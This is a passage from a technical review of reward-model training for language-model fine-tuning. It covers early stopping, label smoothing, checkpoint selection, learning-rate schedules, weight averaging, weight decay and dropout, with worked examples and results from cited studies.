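| 100 | 0.405 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.405 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.405 | 4.56 |

A's score is nearly correct after ten steps, while B's has hardly moved. B overtakes A after about 91 steps and keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Between roughly 10 and 90 steps, A has a sensible score and B's single win has little influence. Stopping after one step keeps A ranked above B but leaves A's score at a quarter of its correct value.

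Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a problem with three responses in which full training produces scores that do arbitrarily badly on new comparisons with a probability of at least 0.09. The proof uses the earlier example of three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, where one inferior response is compared with the best one only once on average. The chance of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the inferior response wins it with a probability of more than 0.26, so the probability of both is at least 0.09.

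Ranking by wins minus losses favours responses that appear often. A response with 550 wins and 450 losses (+100) would rank above one with 60 wins and no losses (+60), although the second has a much better record. One gradient step protects against a lucky win in a rare comparison, but it also undervalues good responses that rarely appear in the data.

The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but most reward models are trained with AdamW, whose first update ignores the size of each gradient. The protection in the theorem comes from B's gradient being 20 times smaller than A's. If the bandit's scores were themselves the weights, AdamW's first step would raise A and B equally, by the learning rate, and they would end up with the same score.

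One gradient step is also much less training than one epoch, which took about 500 updates for InstructGPT's reward model. Language-model datasets don't usually contain 100 comparisons of one response, so the closest equivalent to a rare option is a rare feature. If a phrase appears in one chosen response and in no rejected ones, continued training can keep increasing its effect on the score. The bandit shows how this could happen, but it doesn't establish how many epochs to train for.

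### Replacing hard labels with soft ones

Early stopping limits how long the network trains on an unreliable label. The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, changes the label itself. Each comparison starts with a label of 1 for the response that won. After every epoch, the algorithm mixes the label with the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − ρ)·old label + ρ·σ(margin)

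Here ρ sets how quickly the labels change, and the margin is the winning response's score minus the other's. In the language-model experiments, ρ was 0.7. If the model gives the winner a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss on that comparison is now lowest at a margin of log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94. With the original label of 1, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew.

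The method relies on scores changing faster for common comparisons than for rare ones. If a pair of responses appears many times, its margin can reach the right value before the labels have changed much. The margin of a pair that appears once stays near zero, so its label drifts towards one half and the comparison loses its influence.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the method's scores become accurate for common pairs if the labels barely change over the whole run. That condition fails when each epoch replaces 70 per cent of every label. They also prove that all responses end up with equal scores if training continues until nothing changes, so the method still depends on stopping in time. The true rewards are one of the fixed points of a second version of the algorithm, but in preliminary tests that version overfitted and performed worse than the first.

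In the language-model experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to relabel pairs of responses to HH prompts, then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. Held-out loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but with smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off.

They then took the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss from each method and trained a 125-million-parameter policy against it. The gold score started to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but continued to rise with the smoothed one. Both reward models were stopped early, so the comparison shows that smoothing did better than a well-chosen ordinary checkpoint. It also shows that choosing the ordinary checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not prevent overoptimization. The KL coefficient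 was only 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT, so the policy was free to move far from its starting point. A stronger penalty might have reduced the difference between the two reward models.

On TL;DR, the two methods produced reward models with similar held-out losses and accuracies, but the policies optimized against them differed substantially in gold score. Similar held-out results therefore do not guarantee similar gold scores after optimization.

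### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who saves several checkpoints can choose between them by held-out loss, held-out accuracy, accuracy on unfamiliar data or the quality of the policies trained with them. The best checkpoint will often depend on which measure is used.

Held-out loss depends on the size of every margin and penalizes overconfidence, so it is a reasonable way to choose a checkpoint when the reward scale matters. However, choosing by held-out loss can rule out a later checkpoint that ranks responses better but has inflated scores. To avoid this, the developer can divide each checkpoint's scores by a constant chosen to minimize its held-out loss before comparing checkpoints. This removes the loss caused by uniform overconfidence without changing any rankings.

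Held-out accuracy, which Singhal and colleagues used, avoids the problem of scale but is noisy on a small set. Wang and colleagues had 352 validation pairs, so an accuracy of 75 per cent would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, although two checkpoints tested on the same pairs will usually differ by less than this implies.

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on unfamiliar data better reflects what a developer wants to know, but the final test then has to use different data. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten updates and shortlisted the three with the lowest held-out loss, along with the last one. They kept whichever scored highest on RewardBench and reported that score. Part of the best checkpoint's lead is usually due to chance, which biases the reported score upward. Splitting the benchmark by prompt, with one part for selection and the other for reporting,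 would remove this bias.

Testing the resulting policy is the most direct method, but it takes the most compute. Malik and colleagues did this for some of their reward models, using best-of-16 sampling and reinforcement learning. For best-of-16, each reward model chose among responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT to questions from seven benchmarks. For reinforcement learning, they trained the same language model against the reward model and averaged its scores on nine tasks. Its average before this training was 54.1. The table shows the four cases in which only the number of epochs changed. "Tulu RL base" is the Tulu model after its final stage of training.

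| Reward model | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, Tulu data, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| Tulu base, Tulu data, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Tulu RL base, both datasets, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |

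Best-of-16 results moved in the same direction as RewardBench 2 each time, though usually by less. Reinforcement learning results changed much less. Two extra epochs at the highest learning rate lowered the reward model's RewardBench 2 score by 5.8 points but the trained policy's score by only 0.5. Two reward models with identical listed settings led to policies that differed by 0.8, so most of the changes in the last column are within ordinary variation. The 1.5-point fall with Skywork data is larger, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

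These policy scores may understate the harm from extra epochs. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate policy checkpoint across several settings. This hides any later deterioration as the policy exploits errors in the reward model. The results show that an overtrained reward model can still be useful for a while, but not how it behaves under prolonged optimization.

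### Whether in-distribution stopping protects against distribution shift

If all the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data, early stopping based on them can catch memorized labels and inflated margins, because both raise the held-out loss, but not a shortcut that works equally well on the training and held-out pairs.

Length is one such shortcut. Singhal and colleagues found that always choosing the longer response matches the label on 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs. A reward model can therefore gain held-out accuracy by favouring length. They stopped training their WebGPT model when held-out accuracy stopped rising, at 61.5 per cent. Across eight responses to the same prompt, the model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with response length.

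The weakness showed during reinforcement learning, when the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length and compared the policy's scores before and after training within each group. Only 2 per cent of the increase in reward remained, so nearly all of it came from longer answers, despite early stopping.

Changing the data had a larger effect. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a response to the prompt is preferred to a response written for a different prompt. Length does not reliably predict the label in these pairs. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and held-out accuracy rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent. Held-out accuracy therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the new model, even though it depended much less on length.

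More epochs might strengthen or weaken such a shortcut. In the five-epoch runs, the model favoured the longer response in most of the pairs with the largest average margins, including many that it confidently ranked wrongly. Singhal and colleagues averaged these margins over epochs two to five, so their analysis does not show whether the reliance on length changed during training.

Even with unfamiliar test data, one stopping point may not suit every kind of shift. In Malik and colleagues' sweep, a second epoch raised the overall score of the Qwen-based reward model by just 0.3 points, but the scores for individual areas changed by much more. (The column headings in the sweep appear to be out of order, so the names here follow the matching rows in the paper's main results.)

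| Area of RewardBench 2 | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 73.3 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Precise instruction-following | 38.1 | 31.9 | 32.5 |
| Mathematics | 70.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Focus | 63.2 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| Ties | 47.5 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

The first four areas scored best after one epoch, and the last two after two. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, especially for instruction-following, which has few prompts. The improvement in Focus has more support, because a second epoch also raised that score by about 11 points with the Tulu base at the same learning rate, on both Tulu and Skywork data. A developer might therefore stop this Qwen model after one epoch if safety mattered most, or train it for a second to help it stay on topic. The sweep does not include held-out loss on the original preference data, so it is unclear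 which checkpoint early stopping on that loss would have chosen.

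## Learning rate, schedule and averaging of weights

Training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate can move a reward model further from the language model it started from. The learning rate also affects how much random variation remains in the final weights and how quickly a new scalar head learns.

### What the learning rate controls

Each AdamW update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over a run approximately limits how far any weight can move. For 500 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, that limit is about 0.005, but if the steps are in random directions, a weight typically ends up only about 0.0002 from where it started.

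Random steps matter because each batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient. Suppose a single weight has an ideal value, the loss rises on either side of it with curvature c, and each batch's gradient has a random error with variance s². Plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η never settles on the ideal value. It leaves the weight fluctuating around it with

variance = η·s²/(c·(2 − η·c)) ≈ η·s²/(2c)

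With c = s = 1, the variance is 0.053 at η = 0.1 and 0.0050 at η = 0.01. AdamW rescales the steps, but the variance still grows roughly in proportion to η. For reward models this is only a guide, since a one-epoch run may end before the weights reach a minimum, and the Bradley–Terry loss may not have a minimum.

The scalar head usually starts from random weights, while the layers beneath it are already well trained. In the runs by Aouad and colleagues, the initial head weights had a standard deviation of 0.02. If hidden states have 1,024 entries and those of two responses differ by about 1 in every entry, the random head gives the responses a margin of about 0.02 × √1,024 = 0.64, with a random sign. An AdamW update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ that moves every head weight in the helpful direction adds about 10⁻⁵ × 1,024 = 0.01 to the margin. The head needs about 60 such updates before the learned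 part of the margin is as large as the random part.

While the reward head is still mostly random, the gradient that reaches the hidden state is proportional to the head's weights, so the lower layers adapt to those random weights. Initializing the head with small weights does little to prevent this, because AdamW largely normalizes away the gradient's scale. Lowering the learning rate or adding warmup does not help either, because both slow the head and the lower layers together. At a tenth of the learning rate, for example, this period takes ten times as many updates, each of which moves the lower layers a tenth as far. A separate, higher learning rate for the head would let it learn faster relative to the lower layers.

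### Whether a random head distorts pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) argues that this coupling can make a network perform worse on unfamiliar inputs. The paper compares fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only the head. Its argument holds even for a tiny linear network.

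Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The pretrained layer computes one feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the correct output is twice that feature. In all the training inputs, x₂ is zero, so fine-tuning can change the head and the weight on x₁, but the weight on x₂ has no gradient and stays at 0.8. With very small steps, the square of the head minus the square of the x₁ weight stays constant, which determines their final values.

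| Head at the start | Head at the end | Weight on x₁ at the end | Output for (1, 0); correct value 1.2 | Output for (0, 1); correct value 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (from linear probing) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| −1 | −1.25 | −0.96 | 1.20 | −1.00 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly. When the head starts at zero, the x₁ weight grows along with it, so the head and the output for (0, 1) both end at about half their correct values. When the head starts at −1, the x₁ weight changes sign to compensate, and the output for (0, 1) has the wrong sign. Early stopping does not help in the second row, because the head rises from 0 to 1.02 and never reaches 2. AdamW wouldn't prevent the problem either, because if the head and the x₁ weight moved equally fast from that start, the output for (0, 1) would be about 0.67.

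Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test inputs extend outside the directions covered by the training data, then when fine-tuning starts from a random or zero head, the error on those test inputs stays above zero throughout training. The result holds for an infinitesimally small learning rate. They propose linear probing first, then fine-tuning all the weights from the resulting head.

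The experiments tested this on image classifiers under ten kinds of distribution shift, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

For each task, Kumar and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the one with the best accuracy on familiar images. When they instead chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the unfamiliar images, fine-tuning rose to only 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 for linear probing, so poor tuning explains little of the gap. Fine-tuning did beat linear probing when the shift was very small or the pretrained features were weaker.

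Reward models meet some of the conditions for this kind of distortion. They start from capable pretrained networks, and a randomly initialized head is common. Aouad and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues used one, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did too. However, a language model's last hidden state is used to predict the next token, and it may not contain a good linear measure of response quality. The features would then need to change substantially, and a reward model would be closer to the image classifiers with weak features, for which fine-tuning did better.

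The evidence for distortion comes from image classifiers, and the size of the effect in reward models is unknown. This could be tested directly by training reward models from the same language model with random and linear-probed heads, using several seeds for each, and comparing their accuracy on familiar pairs and on pairs with new prompts and new response models. If distortion matters, the probed heads should help more on the unfamiliar pairs.

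### How sensitive reward models are to the learning rate

Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate of InstructGPT's reward model by up to 50 per cent gave similar performance. Their final rate was 9 × 10⁻⁶, so this covers a threefold range, from 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. They also report that their 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably across a wide range of rates, while training at 175 billion parameters was less stable. They give no figures for either finding.

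Aouad and colleagues found a wider working range, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. They then compared 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁵ in pilot runs on 75,000 comparisons, measuring the final loss on 512 comparisons from 64 held-out prompts. The higher rate gave a lower loss every time. With batches of 600, these pilots had only 125 updates, so no weight could move much more than 0.00025 at the lower rate. The lower rate may have done worse because the runs were too short for it. The higher rate could also have done better partly because it brought the margins closer to the right scale. The main experiments used the same rate for every run length, although the best rate may well differ between a run of one update and a run of 500.

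The best learning rate also seems to depend on model size. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested at least seven rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and chose 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a 6.7-billion-parameter one. A rate that works well for a small proxy reward model may therefore be too high for a larger one.

A sevenfold change in learning rate can matter on unfamiliar prompts, even within Aouad and colleagues' working range. In Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 sweep, which used unfamiliar prompts, raising the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered the one-epoch score by 4.4 points. Aouad and colleagues chose their rate using new prompts from the same collection, with responses from the same language model that wrote the training responses, so the results above don't show that the rate has little effect out of distribution.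 The two projects used different base models and data, so Malik and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the wider range would fail in Aouad and colleagues' setting.

In *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to rate AI-generated videos. They chose the settings for its first training stage by the stability of the training loss as well as by accuracy on their own benchmark, because high accuracy there might reflect overfitting. Their critic writes an explanation before giving its ratings, so its best settings may not suit an ordinary reward model. A stable training loss is also only an indirect sign of generalization.

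### Constant, linear and cosine schedules

A constant schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak until the end. A linear schedule lowers it by the same amount at each update, and a cosine schedule lowers it slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. For a peak η₀, a floor η_min and T updates, the cosine rate at update t is

η_t = η_min + ½(η₀ − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

The table gives the rate at different points in a run, as a share of the peak and leaving out warmup.

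| Schedule | After a quarter | Halfway | After three quarters | At the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear to zero | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cosine to zero | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cosine to 10 per cent | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Two runs with the same peak learning rate can allow the weights to move by different amounts if their schedules differ. InstructGPT's reward model used a cosine schedule that fell to 10 per cent of its peak, while Aouad and colleagues used a constant rate. Their peaks were almost equal and both ran for about 500 updates at most, but the rates summed over all updates come to about 0.0026 for InstructGPT and 0.005 for Aouad and colleagues' largest run. An experiment that changes the schedule without adjusting the peak would mix the effect of decay with that of less training.

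Decay also changes which comparisons have the most influence. With a linear schedule, the last tenth of the updates accounts for only 1 per cent of the summed learning rate, compared with 10 per cent under a constant schedule. This matters most in a one-epoch run. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, each batch of 600 comparisons came from just two prompts, so its gradient partly reflected the peculiarities of those prompts. The experiments used a constant rate, so the last few prompts had as much weight as any others, and no later small steps averaged out their effect.

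The formula for a single fluctuating weight implies that lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak eventually reduces the variance of this noise to about a tenth of its earlier value, provided that the run continues long enough at low rates for the earlier fluctuations to fade. A very short learning rate decay phase would leave much of the earlier noise in place.

There is little evidence on whether the choice of learning rate schedule improves reward models. Ouyang and colleagues say that training was not very sensitive to the schedule, but they don't say which schedules they tried. None of the reward-model studies discussed so far reports a controlled comparison of constant, linear and cosine schedules, with the peak learning rate tuned separately for each and accuracy measured out of distribution. The choice among them rests mainly on experience with other networks.

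### Averaging weights across training runs

Averaging weights can reduce the same noise without lowering the learning rate. If M runs have independent errors of equal variance, the average of their weights has 1/M of that variance. In the one-weight example, averaging ten runs at η = 0.1 gives a variance of 0.0053, about the same as that of a single run that has settled at η = 0.01.

Averaging checkpoints from one run takes less compute than averaging independent runs, but it is less effective because the checkpoints' errors are correlated. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a low curvature of 0.001, the errors of two checkpoints 2,000 updates apart still have a correlation of 0.82. Averaging them lowers the variance by only 9 per cent, while averaging two independent runs would halve it.

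Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, applied averaging across runs to reward models. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model and replaced them with a single network whose every weight is the mean of the corresponding weights. To make the members differ, they varied four things:

- the order of the training comparisons
- the learning rate, chosen from 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴
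- the dropout rate, either 5 or 10 per cent
- the starting checkpoint, taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of an earlier fine-tuning run on good summaries

The members also have to stay similar enough for their average to work. Two networks trained from scratch can compute similar functions with their internal units in different orders, so averaging their weights would combine unrelated units. Shared pretraining keeps the units aligned. Ramé and colleagues also gave every member the same initial head, trained by linear probing. They cite Kumar and colleagues for the reason, which is that a good initial head limits how far the features move. Because every member used this head, the experiments don't show how much it contributed.

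Researchers tested whether the weights of reward models in an ensemble could be averaged by moving in a straight line from one member's weights to another's. At each point on the line, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of the two members' accuracies. This property, called linear mode connectivity, held for members with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints.

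### Why averaging weights differs from averaging scores

An ordinary ensemble averages its members' scores. If the members differ only in the scalar head, this gives the same result as averaging their weights, because (w₁·h + w₂·h)/2 = ((w₁ + w₂)/2)·h. The results differ when the layers beneath the head also vary between members, because the score then depends on products of weights from different layers.

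Suppose two reward models have learned to detect whether a summary covers the main point, but only the first has also learned to detect a phrase that happens to appear in a few mislabelled training examples. In the first model, a lower layer extracts the phrase and the head uses it to adjust the score. Averaging the two models' scores halves the phrase's effect, while averaging their weights leaves a quarter of it, because it halves both the extraction and the head's response. Neither method changes the effect of covering the main point.

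Ramé and colleagues generalize this example to many members in a simplified two-layer model. If each run has probability p of learning a feature, the feature's contribution is proportional to p under score averaging and to p² under weight averaging. A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn therefore outweighs one that 20 per cent learn by 4.5 to 1 under score averaging and by about 20 to 1 under weight averaging. The model assumes that features are independent and that a run learns each feature either fully or not at all.

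Weight averaging favours the features that most runs learn, whether or not they are the correct ones. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every model being averaged relies on length, the averaged model probably will too. A useful feature that only a few runs learn would lose most of its influence.

In a test with a quarter of the training labels swapped, weight averaging reproduced the swapped labels less often than score averaging did, so it had memorized fewer errors. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, similarly or slightly more accurate on held-out pairs, and more accurate on unfamiliar pairs, by at most about two percentage points.

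### What the averaged reward models achieved

Ramé and colleagues trained their reward models on TL;DR summaries written by versions of GPT-3, with preference labels from a large PaLM 2 model. They tested the models under response shift, using 92,000 pairs of summaries from a different family of models. Averaging the weights of two reward models improved accuracy on these pairs by less than a percentage point over the individual models. Averaging two checkpoints from the same run, taken at 8,000 and 10,000 steps, helped less than averaging models from separate runs, as expected given that such checkpoints are correlated.

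The effect on policies was larger. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model. When a larger reward model scored the policies as an independent check, the scores of those trained against single reward models rose and then collapsed. Averaging more models delayed the collapse and allowed a weaker KL penalty, although averaging ten did not produce a higher peak score than averaging six. In best-of-n sampling, the averaged models also chose better summaries than either of the two best individual models.

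The averaged model was compared with the most accurate of ten single reward models, which is a fairly demanding baseline. But Ramé and colleagues chose which models to average by ranking all ten by accuracy on the unfamiliar test pairs, so the averaged model's accuracy on those same pairs is somewhat inflated. When they added models from worst to best, accuracy was lower until they included the better ones.

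The evidence that averaging weights beats averaging scores is narrower, because the policy experiments included score ensembles of only two members. A score ensemble of six might have matched the six-member weight average. The PaLM 2 model that labelled the training data also judged the win rates, so any bias in its preferences would count as quality in both the labels and the win rates. The members differed in several settings, so the policy results can't show how much varying the learning rate contributed.

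Wolf and colleagues later averaged the weights of the reward models from successive rounds of labelling and retraining, and judged the resulting policies with a gold reward model. After four rounds, the averaged model did no better overall than the latest reward model, and differed little from a score ensemble except at moderate KL divergences. Training one reward model on all the accumulated data worked best.

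Wolf and colleagues averaged reward models trained on responses from different policies, whereas Ramé and colleagues' models were all trained on the same comparisons. A model from an early round may lack features that became useful only when the policy changed, and averaging would then dilute what the latest model had learned. Wolf and colleagues' models were also small, at 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and started with randomly initialized heads. Their result is therefore evidence against averaging across rounds of data collection, but it does not show whether averaging several runs on the accumulated data would help.

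## Weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates

Averaging weights takes several training runs, but developers can also regularize a single run. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, dropout adds noise to the network's internal signals during training, and low-rank updates restrict how the weights can change. All three are common in reward-model training, but few developers have tested what each one contributes.

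### How far weight decay moves the weights

AdamW's decay term multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every update, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. If nothing else changed the weight, T updates would multiply it by

(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ exp(−ηλT)

When the learning rate varies during the run, the sum of the learning rates over all updates replaces ηT.

A typical reward-model run might have a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁵, a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1 and T = 1,000 steps. Decay then removes ηλT = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of each weight, so a weight of 0.02 loses 0.00002. Over the same run, AdamW's gradient steps can move that weight by up to 0.01 if they all point the same way, and typically by about 0.0003 if their directions are random. Decay is therefore weak even compared with gradient steps in random directions.

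Small reductions could compound across layers. In a plain stack of 30 layers, weakening the signal by 0.1 per cent at each layer would shrink the output by about 3 per cent. Language models rescale their hidden states between layers, which cancels much of this effect. Any remaining shrinkage mostly reduces all scores together and leaves their order unchanged.

In this run, λ would have to be about 10 for weight decay to remove 10 per cent of each weight, and about 70 to remove half. Training for longer at a higher learning rate also increases the decay, which is why weight decay matters more in pretraining. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 updates, ηλT is 3, and decay alone would leave only 5 per cent of a starting weight.

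*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger decay during language-model pretraining steadily narrowed the gap between validation and training loss. This result does not apply to fine-tuning runs where ηλT is thousands of times smaller. The same paper found that stronger decay tends to make categories more linearly separable in a network's internal representations. A reward model's scalar head can only use linear differences in the hidden state, so weight decay during the base model's pretraining may affect the reward model more than decay during its own training.

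### Decay towards the pretrained weights

When ordinary weight decay is strong enough to have a noticeable effect, it shrinks the pretrained weights as well as the changes that fine-tuning makes to them. Training can rebuild features needed to fit the preference data, but it provides no gradient toward rebuilding features that matter only for unfamiliar prompts.

An alternative is to pull each weight towards its pretrained value θ₀:

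θ ← θ − ηλ(θ − θ₀)

This shrinks only the change made by fine-tuning. The table compares the two rules for a weight that starts at 0.02 and receives 1,000 upward gradient steps of 10⁻⁵ each.

| Decay coefficient λ | Share of the pretrained weight left by ordinary decay | Final weight, decay towards zero | Final weight, decay towards the pretrained value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
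| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.0298 | 0.0300 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 0.0276 | 0.0295 |
| 100 | 36.8% | 0.0137 | 0.0263 |

At λ = 100, ordinary weight decay leaves the weight below its starting value of 0.02, although every gradient step pushed it up. Decay towards the pretrained value reduces only the increase, from 0.0100 to 0.0063.

Decay towards the pretrained weights would probably be the better way to keep a reward model close to its base model. But it would limit useful changes as well as harmful ones, so too much would prevent the model from learning the preferences. None of the reward-model studies discussed so far tests it.

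### Weight decay in published reward models

Several published recipes do not list weight decay. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists the optimizer, learning rate, schedule, warmup and dropout rate, but not weight decay. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) also omits it from a detailed table of reward-model settings.

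A training run may have used weight decay even if the paper does not report it, because software libraries have different defaults. PyTorch's AdamW uses 0.01, while Hugging Face's standard training code uses zero. In the typical run above, a value of 0.01 would remove only 0.01 per cent of each weight, so the omission should rarely affect attempts to reproduce a result.

Some papers do give a value for weight decay. Aouad and colleagues used 0.001. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, set it to 1/√n for n training examples, reasoning that scarce data call for more regularization. The formula gives 0.0045 for 50,000 comparisons. At that value, weight decay would shrink the trained weights by only 0.09 per cent over 1,000 updates, even at the highest learning rate their rules allow, 2 × 10⁻⁴. They did not test the formula against other values.

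None of these papers varies weight decay alone in a language-model reward model and measures the effect on unfamiliar data. The closest experiment is an ablation in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that removes the reward predictor's penalty on squared weights, leaving dropout as the only regularization. That predictor scored clips of Atari games and simulated robots and kept learning from new comparisons as the policy changed, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model for one epoch on a fixed dataset.

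The calculation above suggests that comparing λ = 0 with λ = 0.1 would mostly measure variation between seeds. A more useful experiment would include values of λ between about 1 and 100, and compare decay towards zero with decay towards the pretrained weights.

### Weight decay in a 20-feature reward

Weight decay can matter when a reward has few weights and a high learning rate. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe such a case at OpenAI. They wanted to adjust how a chatbot refuses unsafe requests without retraining its reward model, so they added a second reward to the first:

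total reward = reward-model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each feature φ is a number between 0 and 1. Most are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user", is true. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the right response was to comply, refuse firmly or decline with care.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights w on pairs of synthetic responses whose correct ranking followed from the rules. They used a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other. Beyond that point, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it does not push the margin higher.

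Training ran for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.05, so ηλT was 0.5. Under AdamW's rule, decay alone would have left 61 per cent of each starting weight. But the paper names Adam rather than AdamW, and PyTorch's standard Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling it. In that case, the formula gives only a rough estimate of the decay's strength. At convergence, this form of decay balances the hinge loss against a penalty of (λ/2)·Σw², which favours the smallest weights that still put the responses in the right order.

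Mu and colleagues chose the largest weight decay that did not raise the test-set error rate, which was the share of comparisons in which the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. This kept the added reward as small as possible while still correcting the ranking. If the weights became too small, the original reward-model score would outweigh the rules and errors would increase.

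In a separate experiment, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand and then multiplied them all by ten, which raised the share of firm refusals written in the ideal style from 2.9 to 67.5 per cent. Weight decay could therefore change the policy by changing the balance between the two rewards, even without overfitting.

Overfitting was unlikely anyway, because the fit had only about 20 weights and thousands of prompts, and Mu and colleagues found that around 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. They do not report error rates at other decay values or train policies to compare them. The case supports a sensible way to choose weight decay but does not estimate how much decay improves generalization.

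### What dropout penalizes

Dropout switches off each unit with probability p during training and divides the signals of the remaining units by 1 − p, so the average signal stays the same. At test time, all units are on.

If dropout acts independently on the inputs to a scalar head, it adds noise to the score with

variance = p/(1 − p) · Σ(wᵢhᵢ)²

where wᵢhᵢ is the contribution of unit i. Suppose a response scores 1.2 and p is 0.2. If one unit supplies the whole score, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. If ten units supply 0.12 each, it is only 0.19. With a squared-error loss, the average training loss rises by exactly the variance, so training favours scores spread across many units.

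Dropout can make it harder for a reward model to memorize an example through a few unusual features. It protects less against a shortcut such as response length, which many units may encode.

### Dropout in early mathematical verifiers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) reports the clearest dropout experiment on a learned critic. Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 primary-school word problems, and used it to train verifiers based on GPT-3. A separate copy of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, then trained the verifier on these labels for one epoch. At test time, the verifier scored 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system returned the highest-scoring one.

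In a single epoch, the verifier saw each solution once but each problem 100 times, always with the same correct answer. It could therefore memorize the answers to the training problems without learning to check the reasoning, and those memorized answers would not help with a new problem.

Cobbe and colleagues compared two training objectives with a 6-billion-parameter model. A solution-level verifier predicts whether the final answer is correct once, after the whole solution. A token-level verifier makes the same prediction after every token. The solution-level verifier learned faster at first but soon overfitted. The token-level verifier eventually overtook it and was still improving late in training.

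Cobbe and colleagues then added 20 per cent dropout, a rate they chose by testing several values. Solution-level verifiers improved significantly, reaching roughly the same performance as token-level verifiers, which gained only slightly. The results are presented as learning curves without stated solve rates, so the gains are hard to compare precisely with those from other settings.

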